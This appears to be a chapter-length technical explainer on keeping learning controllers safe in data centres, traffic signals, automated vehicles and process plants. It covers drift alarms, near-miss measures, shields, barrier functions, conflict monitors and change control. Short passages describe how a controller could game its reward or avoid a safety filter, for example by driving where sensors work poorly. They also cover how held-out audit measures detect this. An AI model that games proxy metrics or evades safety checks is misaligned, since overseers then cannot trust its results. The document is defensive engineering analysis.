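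*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, compares two ways of enforcing temperature limits on a learning controller. The first subtracts points from the reward when servers get too hot. The second trains the controller to imitate existing operation, then corrects any unsafe action before it takes effect. The second method had far fewer violations and still saved substantial power, which supports the decision on I-24 to remove unsafe speed limits from the controller's choices.

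The review also describes a controller that checks the temperature of each rack of servers instead of treating the whole room as equally warm. If nine racks are at 24 °C and one is at 34 °C, the average is 25 °C. A controller that had to keep only the average below 27 °C could save energy by letting the hot rack get hotter.

Zhan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed results among the newer deployments. They put a learning controller in charge of air-cooling units in a working data centre, training it on records of past operation so that it didn't have to experiment on live servers. They reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent, with no violations of the safety limits in 2,000 hours of tests, or about 83 days. A fault that occurred once a year on average would have an 80 per cent chance of not appearing in that time.

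Learning controllers have also been used in chemical plants. In early 2022, one from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation process for 35 days. It kept the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year. The task resembles the one at Texas City, except that the controller's job included managing the liquid level.

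There is still little public evidence on such systems. The September review finds that deployments have not kept pace with the algorithms, and readers can't tell from the reported savings how the energy was saved. A controller can cut energy use by 15 per cent by coordinating its chillers better, which doesn't reduce safety, or by letting the servers run closer to their temperature limit. Operators could show which it was by publishing how far temperatures stayed below the limit before and after the change, including on the hottest days.

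## Detecting drift before there is an accident

Road agencies have mostly judged safety by counting crashes, but a modest change in safety takes a great many crashes to detect. A data centre, by contrast, can record every minute how close its servers are to their temperature limit.

### How many crashes it takes

Suppose a road would have n crashes in some period at its old rate. Chance alone makes the count vary by about √n, so an analyst who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm should report a rise only if the count exceeds n + 1.645√n. If the true rate has gone up by 20 per cent, the count will pass that mark 80 per cent of the time when

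0.2n = 1.645√n + 0.84√(1.2n)

The formula gives about 165 crashes. The I-95 corridor in Virginia had about 57 Friday crashes a year before the new speed limits, so collecting enough Friday data would take nearly three years. The formula assumes that the analyst knows the old rate exactly. An analyst who has to estimate it from an equally long period before the change needs about 340 expected crashes in each period. Detecting a doubling of the rate takes only about 10 crashes.

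The safer a system is, the longer it takes to record enough crashes to detect drift. Waymo reports that over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, it had 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer, which leaves about three. At that rate, Waymo would have to drive 15 billion miles to reach 165 expected crashes, which would take about 70 years at the 4 million miles a week it says it now drives. Crashes that set off an airbag are more common, and reaching 165 of them would take nearly three years.

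By the time a company had enough crash data to detect drift, its cars would be running different software. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that common crash models assume a constant rate, which a software update can change. Combining data from several companies may not help enough. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined four years of the collision reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles. Collisions per million miles fell, but a trend at least that strong would appear 27 per cent of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

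### Near misses as a faster count

At a junction with one crash a year and one near miss an hour, it takes about a week to collect 165 near misses. Near misses are a useful substitute for crashes only if a 20 per cent rise in near misses means something like a 20 per cent rise in crashes. Researchers call the number or severity of near misses, when used this way, a surrogate safety measure. Two of the most common are lengths of time.

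Time to collision (TTC), which the Melbourne model used to weight near misses, is the time left before two road users would hit each other. When one car follows another, TTC is the distance between them divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds. Analysts commonly treat a TTC of 1.5 seconds or less as a serious conflict.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car that enters a junction late clears the middle one second before a car from the side street gets there, the PET is one second, even if the two were never on course to collide. *PRISA* (2026) recommends time to collision (TTC) for rear-end conflicts and PET for crossing conflicts.

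Time to collision (TTC) is infinite for two cars travelling at the same speed, however close together they are, so a controller could cut every gap in a lane from 1.5 seconds to 0.5 without creating a TTC conflict until somebody braked. Post-encroachment time (PET) does not account for speed, so a one-second miss at 10 mph counts the same as one at 50 mph. Sensor errors also affect both measures. *HERMES* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic measurements of PET were generally more robust than those of TTC, but neither was as reliable as calculations from the vehicles' true paths.

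According to *PRISA*, validation studies have found that simulated conflicts correlate with real crashes at signal-controlled junctions. Some correlation would exist anyway, because busy junctions have more of both. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which compares hard braking with police-reportable crashes in California and Virginia, accounts for other risk factors such as road layout. It notes that a surrogate measure is valid if it leads to the same conclusions as crash data, so its validity depends on what it is used for. A measure that ranks junctions correctly may still miss drift, because detecting drift requires near misses to rise when the crash risk at the same junction rises.

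### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any on record, such as a flood higher than a river has yet reached. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes how Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to right-angle collisions at urban junctions in 2006, using post-encroachment time (PET). Earlier methods estimated crashes by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. Extreme value theory instead measures how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to a collision, and extends that curve to a PET of zero seconds. It needs no crash records, but it assumes the curve stays smooth down to zero. That may be wrong if most near misses involve a driver who reacted late and most crashes involve one who never reacted.

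With TTC, the analyst keeps only the encounters closer than a threshold of u seconds and fits a curve with two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ. The chance that one of these encounters reaches zero seconds is

R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

If the threshold is 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.4 and ξ is −0.2, then R is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. If ξ is −0.25, R falls to about 1 in 65,000. At −0.27, the curve ends before it reaches zero, so the model predicts no crashes. Pan Liu (2025) warns in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* that an arbitrary threshold can bias the result, and proposes estimating it from the data.

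*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compares crash rates predicted from simulated traffic conflicts with police records for five junctions in Leeds. The researchers simulated the morning rush hour five times at each junction, using a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. From 2021 to 2023, the junctions averaged between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year. The average of the predictions from the five runs fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the real crash rate at all five junctions. When the researchers combined the runs before fitting the curve, the prediction fell within the interval at three junctions.

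With so few crashes, this is a weak test. For a junction with three crashes in three years, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, and a guess of 1.2 a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. The calculation also applies the rush-hour risk to all 8,760 hours of the year, which should make the predictions too high. Still, the predictions were about the right size without using crash records. Counting the crashes in the same simulations gave 47,304 a year at the junction that actually had 2.67.

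Liu and colleagues also tried two standard rule-based driver models in SUMO, the simulator in which both Pan and colleagues and Alsaqabi trained their controllers. With default settings, every prediction was either zero or statistically invalid. Earlier studies got usable predictions by first calibrating the simulated drivers to paths recorded at the same junctions. An agency could do that at an existing junction, but its recordings would show how people drove under the old signal timing.

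### A running total for slow drift

Whichever measure an agency chooses, it needs a rule for deciding when a change is real. Waiting for one extreme reading works badly for slow drift, because each reading differs only slightly from the last. A cumulative-sum alarm suits slow drift better because it adds up small deviations from a baseline and goes off when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the designers of an automated lane intended an average time gap of 1.50 seconds, and weekly averages normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. Each week the alarm takes the shortfall below 1.50, subtracts an allowance of 0.025 and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero:

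new total = max(0, old total + 1.50 − gap − 0.025)

The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, here 0.20.

| Week | Average gap (s) | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.52 | −0.045 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1.49 | −0.015 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 1.48 | −0.005 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
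| 8 | 1.41 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 9 | 1.44 | 0.035 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.085 | 0.265 (alarm) |

An alarm on single readings, set at the usual three standard deviations, would sound only if the gap fell below 1.35 seconds, so it would not have sounded yet. The gap is also still well above a limit of 1.0 seconds. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, a cumulative-sum alarm takes an average of 9.93 readings to sound and a single-reading alarm takes 43.89, according to the documentation for SigmaXL, a statistics package.

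*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures (Bourazas, 2026), recommends an allowance of half the shift one wants to detect. In the example, that shift is 0.05 seconds. The threshold then determines how often false alarms occur and how long detection takes. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.20 produces a false alarm about once every six and a half years and takes about 8 weeks to detect the shift. Raising the threshold to 0.25 reduces false alarms to one every 18 years but adds two weeks to the delay.

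Either threshold is tolerable for one lane. A city that monitors 500 lanes would get about three false alarms a fortnight at the lower threshold and one at the higher. If staff have to investigate each one, they may start to ignore the alarms.

The 1.50 in the formula also has to stay at the value the designers set. If engineers reset it every few months to the recent average, the gap can keep shrinking without triggering the alarm. Alaska Airlines made a similar mistake when it compared each greasing interval with the previous one.

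### Alarms on the designers' assumptions

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) suggests deciding what to monitor by listing the assumptions that make a design safe. For example, the designers of an air traffic system assume some level of traffic, but traffic may later exceed it. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption has failed or become dangerously weak.

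Nancy Leveson would consider monitoring any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, however unlikely that seems, because engineers' estimates of likelihood have often been badly wrong. For example, engineers assumed that the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries would have one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours.

Collecting more numbers doesn't solve the problem. Before NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, it was tracking 600 metrics a month, and Leveson says none of them helped predict the accident. Two years before the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a deadly gas in 1984, auditors had noted most of the dangerous practices there, but the company didn't make sure anyone corrected them. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm.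 Leveson therefore wants every indicator to have a planned response. She acknowledges that people may recognise some warning signs only with hindsight.

UL's safety standard *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, applies a similar idea to automated vehicles. It calls for a safety case from the developer, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a particular use. Safe Autonomy's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to find out why. By this definition, the radar records of close encounters near Reagan National were only a metric, because nobody had set a threshold for them.

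An automated road system could have one indicator for each form of drift. The thresholds here are only examples.

| Form of drift | Indicator | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A parameter moves to its limit | Share of driving time within 0.1 seconds of the minimum gap | More than 5 per cent in a week |
| People relax a limit | Total change in each clearance time since the original design | A cut of more than 0.3 seconds without new speed measurements |
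| Behaviour changes in a way no limit covers | Longest wait on any approach to a junction | Longer than any wait during the approved trial |

The indicator for relaxed limits adds up all changes since the original design, so that a series of small cuts does not go unnoticed. Behaviour that no limit covers is the hardest to monitor, because an engineer who thought to measure it, for example by tracking the longest wait, would probably have limited it already. Detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one need less foresight, but gave mixed results on the merging task. A presentation on UL 4600 from the Holmes Safety Association (2020) suggests a broader check of whether data from the field look as expected.

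According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues' *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600 does not accept counts of past incidents as the only indicators. The standard strongly recommends comparing early-warning indicators with those counts and recalibrating those indicators. The paper also proposes an alarm to check the indicators themselves, which would sound whenever an accident happened and no early-warning indicator had crossed its threshold. Possible responses range from lowering the vehicles' speed to grounding the fleet. The paper analyses how such a scheme could fail, but does not test whether indicators prevent accidents.

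### When the near-miss score becomes the reward

An agency that trusts a near-miss measure for monitoring a controller may also want to train the controller on it. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that most researchers calculate these measures after the fact, and explores using them, along with extreme value estimates, as objectives and constraints for control. Used this way, a near-miss measure becomes a proxy metric and can fail in all the ways average speed can.

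The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023) describes a signal controller that researchers in British Columbia trained on predicted crash risk. They trained it in a simulation of a real junction, over 500 runs with random traffic volumes, then tested it with traffic data from video of two junctions in Surrey, recorded in 2012. An extreme value model predicted the crash risk in each signal cycle from the traffic volume, how concentrated arrivals were in the green phase, and the size of the shock waves that form as queues build.

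The team tried two rewards. "Risk of collision" identifies cycles with a predicted crash risk above zero. "Return level" also grades the safe cycles, so the controller can learn from them.

| | Existing signals | Rewarded on risk of collision | Rewarded on return level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky cycles, first junction | 103 | 18 | 13 |
| Risky cycles, second junction | 139 | 22 | 29 |
| Change in travel time per vehicle | – | −16% | −7% |
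| Change in number of stops | – | −32% | −10% |

The controller relies on cars that transmit their position and speed. When half the cars did so, predicted crash risk fell by 43 to 45 per cent. When fewer than 20 per cent of cars do, the safety benefit may not be significant.

These are large improvements, and journeys also became shorter. But the extreme value approach both defined the reward and measured the result, so the numbers mainly show that the controller learned to do what it was rewarded for. The controller trained on return level was also scored on its risk of collision, but this is only a partial check because both measures come from the same kind of model. The 2012 video shows traffic under the old signals, so it can't show whether the new controller causes or prevents near misses.

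The model also predicts risk from traffic conditions, which the controller can change directly. Suppose that, under the old signals, smaller shock waves coincided with fewer near misses because both occurred when traffic was light. A controller that shrinks the shock waves by switching phases more often would lower the predicted risk, but the extra changes to yellow might cause new conflicts. This would be the causal form of Goodhart's law. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the evaluation could not have detected it. An independent check would be to run the controller at a real junction and measure PET from new video.

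Reyad's 2025 thesis, *Advancing intersection safety with adaptive traffic signal control*, describes the same controller and two later developments. One balances crash risk against mobility, and the other coordinates a corridor of three junctions, again taking its safety reward from extreme value models. Mitacs describes a University of British Columbia project with Rogers Communications that would use such a model to adjust signal timing in real time, which could supply the missing check if deployed.

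### Abrupt changes, staged release and held-out measures

A cumulative-sum alarm works because slow drift passes through many intermediate stages, but some changes are abrupt. Pan and colleagues' networks went straight from merging to blocking the ramp, and Waymo's cars began passing more stopped school buses after a single software release.

The alarm may still catch an abrupt change quickly if the change affects the quantity being monitored. In the example, a fall in the average gap from 1.50 seconds to 1.10 would trigger the alarm at the next weekly reading, but a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week could cover that full distance before then. An alarm on time gaps would also never detect a car that kept perfect gaps but drove past a stopped school bus.

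Developers can limit the damage by releasing new software to a few vehicles first. UL says the safety case must cover each software update as well as the initial vehicle, and a staged release can supply some of the evidence. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes one incident per million miles, and engineers take three weeks after the first incident to find the cause and withdraw the update. If the whole fleet has the update, about 12 more incidents would be expected in those three weeks, compared with 0.6 if only 5 per cent of the cars have it. But with the smaller group, the first incident would take about five weeks to appear instead of a few days, so a short trial without incidents is weak evidence that the update is safe. Comparing updated cars with the others on the same streets in the same weeks also controls for weather and traffic.

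A small trial can miss faults that appear only when many vehicles have the new software. The test convoys mentioned earlier became unstable when more than three or four cars with cruise control drove in a line. If 5 per cent of cars have an update and are spread at random, the chance that any given four cars in a row all have it is only about 1 in 160,000.

Developers can also keep a measure out of the reward and use it only for checks. They could train a controller on TTC, for example, and audit it on PET and hard braking. If its TTC score improved while the audit measures got worse, engineers would have reason to suspect reward hacking long before the crash count changed. The measures would have to respond to different dangers. On the lane where every gap shrank to 0.5 seconds, PET between following cars would fall immediately while TTC still showed no conflicts.

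A held-out measure becomes less useful with repeated use, because engineers who keep trying versions until one passes are selecting partly for luck, as with the 20 unsafe settings earlier. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by keeping the measure secret and reporting only whether each version passed, though each result still reveals some information. Crash counts are less vulnerable because they arrive too slowly for engineers to try many versions against them, and they remain the final check on all the faster measures.

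## Safety limits that the optimiser cannot change

Monitoring detects drift after it has begun. Engineers can also keep some limits in separate equipment, so that tuning for throughput cannot change them. Traffic signals and process plants have worked this way for decades.

### The conflict monitor

A signal cabinet contains a controller, which decides when each light changes, and a conflict monitor, which can override it. Newer monitors are often called malfunction management units, but Washington State's transportation department (WSDOT, 2024) treats the two names as synonyms.

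The monitor measures the voltage at the terminals that feed the lamps, so it checks the signals that drivers get, regardless of what the controller commanded, and catches faulty switches as well as software errors. The State of Connecticut requires it to trip when conflicting signals have been on together for 450 milliseconds, in which time a car at 45 mph covers about 30 feet. It must ignore overlaps shorter than 200 milliseconds, which keeps a brief electrical overlap from stopping traffic. It also trips if an approach has had no lit signal for more than a second, or if the controller's supply voltage is wrong.

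Many monitors also check the clearance time. Technicians test this feature by stepping the controller rapidly through yellow and red, according to the City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012). The usual minimum under NEMA TS 2, an American equipment standard, is 2.7 seconds. A monitor with that setting catches a missing or very short yellow, but would not trip if someone cut the yellow on a 45 mph road from 4.3 seconds to 3.3, as in the earlier example.

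A tripped monitor switches the junction to flashing lights. TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* says they should all be red, which drivers treat as an all-way stop. California requires a separate flasher, and Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) adds that removing the controller, the monitor or both must not stop the flashing. In Connecticut, the relays need power to keep the signals in normal operation, so the signals also flash if a relay loses power. After a conflict, the monitor stays tripped until it is reset, even if the power goes off and comes back.

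Connecticut's engineers specify which greens may appear together by soldering wire jumpers onto a card in the monitor. A learning controller might learn that showing two conflicting greens together reduces delay, but it cannot change the jumpers.

### Independent shutdown systems

Process plants separate control from protection in the same way. The control system holds the plant at its set-points. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensor, logic and valve, shuts the process down if a measurement passes a fixed limit. The international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, whose first part is IEC's *Functional safety* (2017).

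The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, says the reason to separate control and shutdown systems is to reduce common-cause, common-mode and systematic failures, in which one fault disables both systems or one mistake is built into both. Suppose a control system lets a tower overfill once in 10 years, and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the tower overflows once in 1,000 years. But if 5 per cent of the control failures come from a level gauge that the shutdown system also uses, the tower overflows about once in 170 years.

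In *Control systems*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends avoiding such shared faults by using different technologies, independent power and other utilities, and physical separation. At Texas City, an independent shutdown system could have stopped the filling despite the faulty gauge.

A shutdown system may sit idle for years, so a failure can go unnoticed until the plant needs it. HSE therefore expects periodic tests for dangerous hidden faults. If such a fault develops once in 50 years on average and technicians test every year, the system is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. Testing every four years raises that to 4 per cent.

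### Limits on average cost

Researchers have several ways to put limits on a learning controller, and they differ in how firmly the limit holds. Constrained reinforcement learning gives the controller a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep within a budget. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual form:

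maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Here d is the budget, and "expected" means that the budget applies to the average over many runs. Suppose the cost of a trip is the number of seconds by which a car's shortest time gap falls below 1.4, and the budget is 0.01 seconds per trip. One policy falls short by 0.01 seconds on every trip. Another keeps a proper gap on 99 trips and lets it fall to 0.4 seconds on the hundredth. Both have an average cost of 0.01, so both satisfy the constraint. At 25 m/s, the first policy puts the car 25 cm too close on every trip, while the second puts it 25 metres too close on one trip in a hundred. If the car ahead brakes hard while the gap is that short, the car behind will probably crash.

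Squaring the shortfall would make the second policy's average 100 times the first's. That would give rare, severe violations more weight, but the limit would still apply to an average. The total also usually counts later violations less than earlier ones. With a discount of 1 per cent per step and eight steps a second, a violation 40 seconds into a run counts only 4 per cent as much as one at the start.

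Training commonly uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets the price of exceeding the budget. The program maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

and raises λ while the cost is over budget, then lowers it while the cost is under. This is the shadow price from the time-gap example, except that the program finds it by trial. Hazra and colleagues note that such methods are prone to violations and oscillation in practice. A high λ makes the policy cautious, the caution lowers λ, and the policy becomes bold again.

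Their own method gives the policy a small bonus for staying under the safety budget. The bonus levels off further below the limit and turns smoothly into a penalty above it, so the policy has a reason to slow its approach before it reaches the limit. They prove that if the penalty is large enough and training converges, the result solves the original constrained problem. This also means that if the original solution uses the whole safety budget, the new method will use it too.

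Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, define the cost as the probability of a collision combined with the severity of the harm, so that a minor bump does not count more than a fatal crash merely because it is more likely. They also make training revisit rare, high-risk moments more often, and report lower risk than their baselines on recorded traffic. But the constraint adds up risk over a whole drive, so a car could pass very close to one cyclist and still satisfy it by driving carefully elsewhere.

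A limit on the average is sensible for fuel or noise, where a good hour offsets a bad one. A crash can't be offset this way, so designers who want every action to meet a limit need a safety filter, a separate component that overrides the controller whenever its action would break that limit.

### Removing forbidden actions

Shielding is the simplest safety filter for a controller with a short list of actions. Before each choice, software works out which actions are safe and removes the others, as it does with speed limits on I-24.

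In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a shield for a simulated car that can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. The shield calculates whether the car is a safe distance from the vehicles around it. If the car in front is too close and the one behind is not, the shield removes "speed up" and "hold speed" from the car's options. It allows a lane change only if the other lane is clear.

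A basic shield replaces a forbidden action with the controller's next-best safe one. Yan and colleagues instead trained 11 networks on different subsets of the actions. If the main network chooses an unsafe action, a network trained to drive without that action takes over. If the second network's choice is also unsafe, a third takes over that was trained on only the two remaining actions.

They compared this with a controller rewarded for speed and penalised for collisions, a controller trained with a Lagrange multiplier, and a basic shield. In some tests, cars in the next lane could suddenly cut in.

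| Percentage of runs without a collision | Reward only | Limit on average cost | Basic shield | Yan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane road | 8.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaving at an exit | 62.1 | 40.0 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Two-lane road, cars cutting in | 5.0 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 92.9 |
| Merging, cars cutting in | 62.0 | 48.7 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| Leaving at an exit, cars cutting in | 27.5 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 92.7 |

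In ordinary traffic, either shield prevented nearly every collision, but the shields differed more in efficiency. The car with 11 networks reached its exit in 80.2 per cent of runs, compared with 42.3 per cent for the basic shield and none for the two controllers without a shield. When a shield overrides a controller that never learned to drive within the limits, the car can stay safe but still miss its exit.

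The table is not a clean test of average limits against firm ones. The controller with an average limit crashed more often when merging than the one with no limit, which suggests that its training had gone wrong. Speeds were also low for a highway, at no more than 10 m/s (22 mph). A perfect score in the merging test covers only 1,000 runs of up to 40 seconds, or at most about 11 hours of driving, so the true rate could still be one crash every four hours.

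### How fast the margin may shrink

A shield needs a list of actions to check, but braking and acceleration can take any value. A control barrier function handles these by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. The designers choose a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit, then require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, so it never passes zero as long as the system can meet the requirement.

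Suppose a car must keep a time gap of at least 1.4 seconds. It is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s. The required gap is 1.4 × 25, or 35 metres, so h is 5 metres. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, but braking also lowers the gap the car needs. If a is the car's acceleration,

dh/dt = 20 − 25 − 1.4a

With α set to 0.5 per second, dh/dt must be at least −0.5 × 5, or −2.5. The car must therefore brake at 1.8 m/s² or more. If the controller's command already meets that limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with 1.8 m/s².

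| Gap at these speeds | h | What the filter requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 15 m | Accelerate at no more than 1.8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 10 m | Do not accelerate |
| 40 m | 5 m | Brake at 1.8 m/s² or more |
| 35 m | 0 m | Brake at 3.6 m/s² or more |

The filter corrects the car gently and early, whereas a simple check that h is positive would do nothing until the gap reached 35 metres. A larger α delays the correction. With α at 2 instead of 0.5, the car at 40 metres could still accelerate at up to 3.6 m/s² and would have to brake harder later. An optimiser allowed to tune α for throughput will usually raise it.

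### The distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The example protects a time gap, but it doesn't ask whether that gap is long enough for an emergency stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety starts from the emergency. Its distance rule adds the follower's acceleration a during the reaction time r to the earlier stopping-gap formula:

minimum gap = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)²/(2b_follower) − v_leader²/(2b_leader)

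If the gap is shorter than the safe distance, the following car must brake at b_follower or harder after its reaction time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where something blocks the view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone on the road follows the rules and the assumptions about braking and reaction time hold.

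With a reaction time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 5 m/s² for the follower and 6 m/s² for the leader, the minimum gap for the car in the example is 65.6 metres. At 40 metres the car is already much too close and has to brake at 5 m/s², whereas the time-gap filter required only 1.8 m/s². Designers can combine the two methods by defining h as the actual gap minus the gap this rule requires.

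The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. If the designers assume that the car reacts in 0.2 seconds instead of 1, the minimum gap in the example drops to 36.2 metres, and a gap of 40 metres becomes acceptable. When both cars travel at a steady 25 m/s, the same change raises the flow the rule permits from about 1,740 vehicles an hour to 4,000. An automated car may react that fast, but a company that wants more throughput has far more to gain from changing this assumption than from improving its controller, so somebody should measure the reaction time on the road.

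### How a fixed limit can fail

A filter enforces only the limits that its designers wrote down. A car stopped indefinitely on a ramp meets every rule about following distance, because a stationary car needs no gap. The conflict monitor likewise does not trip when a side street waits ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues objected to relying on constraints for this reason. Keeping a policy close to a trusted one guards against some behaviour that nobody thought to list, so it makes sense to use both methods.

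Other road users can also reduce the safety margin faster than a filter can restore it. On a multi-lane road, Yan and colleagues' car had no collisions in normal traffic, but it collided in 13.4 per cent of runs when other cars cut in, even though it drove 9 per cent slower. The shield can run out of safe actions. If the cars in front and behind are both too close and the next lane is blocked, it allows only "hold speed", which is the least bad choice but still unsafe. A signal can fall back on flashing red, but a car in fast traffic has no equivalent because stopping creates a new danger.

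A backup controller may be less safe than the one it replaces. Yan and colleagues also tested a filter that handed control to the Intelligent Driver Model when the learned policy did something unsafe. In the merging task, only 48.2 per cent of runs with the filter were free of collisions, compared with 97.3 per cent without it. The Intelligent Driver Model has no rule for joining a stream of traffic, which may explain the result.

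The mathematical guarantees depend on correct assumptions about brakes and sensors. If a sensor reads 45 metres when the gap is 40, the filter in the example lets the car hold its speed when it should be braking at 1.8 m/s². Brakes can also be weaker than assumed. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, exactly 1.4 seconds apart, and the leader brakes to a stop at 6 m/s², the filter will command the car behind to brake at up to 5.7 m/s². If that car can brake at only 5 m/s², it will violate the limit after about 2.5 seconds, though it may still stop in time.

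Simulations tend to hide these errors. Yan and colleagues' shield gets the exact position of every car from the simulator. Li and Okhrin predict where vehicles will go, but for pedestrians and cyclists they use the recorded future path with some random noise added, which is information no real car has. A filter that relies on the controller's own cameras also loses much of the independence that IEC 61511 calls for, because neither the filter nor the controller can detect a pedestrian the cameras miss.

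### How often the filter intervenes

A safety filter designed as a last resort can end up intervening routinely. The best permitted setting often lies on the limit, so a controller that optimises for throughput may trigger its filter all day. Suppose the filter fails to correct one dangerous action in 100,000. If interventions rose from 10 to 1,000 a day, with the same filter and the same limit, it would go from missing one about every 27 years to missing one every 100 days.

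The same applies to a shutdown system. If a plant needs its shutdown system once in 10 years, and the system fails one time in 100, it will allow an accident every 1,000 years. If an optimiser then moves the set-point so close to the trip level that the plant needs the system once a year, it will allow an accident every 100 years.

Operators should therefore record how often the filter intervenes, how large each correction is and what caused it. On I-24, the guards changed at least 2 per cent of the policy's choices. Many of those changes may have been small adjustments between neighbouring signs, so the figure alone is neither good nor bad. A steady rise from 2 to 6 per cent would be a reason to investigate, and the cumulative-sum alarm described earlier could detect it.

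An intervention rate of zero also needs checking, since a broken filter never intervenes. WSDOT removes each conflict monitor from its cabinet and connects it to a tester that simulates conflicting signals and supply faults. Engineers could test a software filter in a similar way by disconnecting it from the vehicle, sending it forbidden actions and confirming that it rejects them.

Training can reduce how often the shield intervenes. Yan and colleagues' reward gives no points for speed while the car is too close to another vehicle, which trains the policy to avoid situations where the shield would intervene. When they removed this restriction from the reward, the share of runs without a collision fell from 92.9 to 87.1 per cent on the two-lane road with cars cutting in. When they kept the reward but removed the 11-network shield, the share fell to 38.8 per cent.

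Designers might also subtract points each time the filter intervenes. The controller would then learn to keep its distance from the limit. But the intervention count would become another proxy metric, because the controller could also improve its score by preventing the filter from detecting violations, for example by driving where the sensors work poorly.

### Who may change a limit

People must still be able to change a limit that software protects from the optimiser. Roads get new speed limits, brakes wear, and some margins turn out to be larger than necessary for safety. Change control is the procedure for deciding who may make such a change, what evidence they need, and how they record it. HSE counts it as good practice for safety instrumented systems and includes control over who has access to the software. The IEC 61511 guidance from EEMUA (2025), an association of companies that use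 industrial equipment, has a section on change control and configuration management (keeping a record of what is installed and how it is set).

For an automated lane, engineers might let the controller choose any time gap above 1.5 seconds and store that limit in a filter the controller can't modify. Lowering the limit would require approval from someone who isn't judged on throughput. The request would include measurements of braking and reaction time, the total change since the original design, and the result that would make the agency restore the old value. A determined agency could still relax the limit, but it would have to record its reasons.

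The procedure must also cover everything the limit depends on. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after the company changed how its software predicted other road users, although nobody had edited a rule about buses. On the lane, a new method of estimating speed could shrink the actual gap while the stored figure stayed at 1.5.

Part of this will become a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval law.

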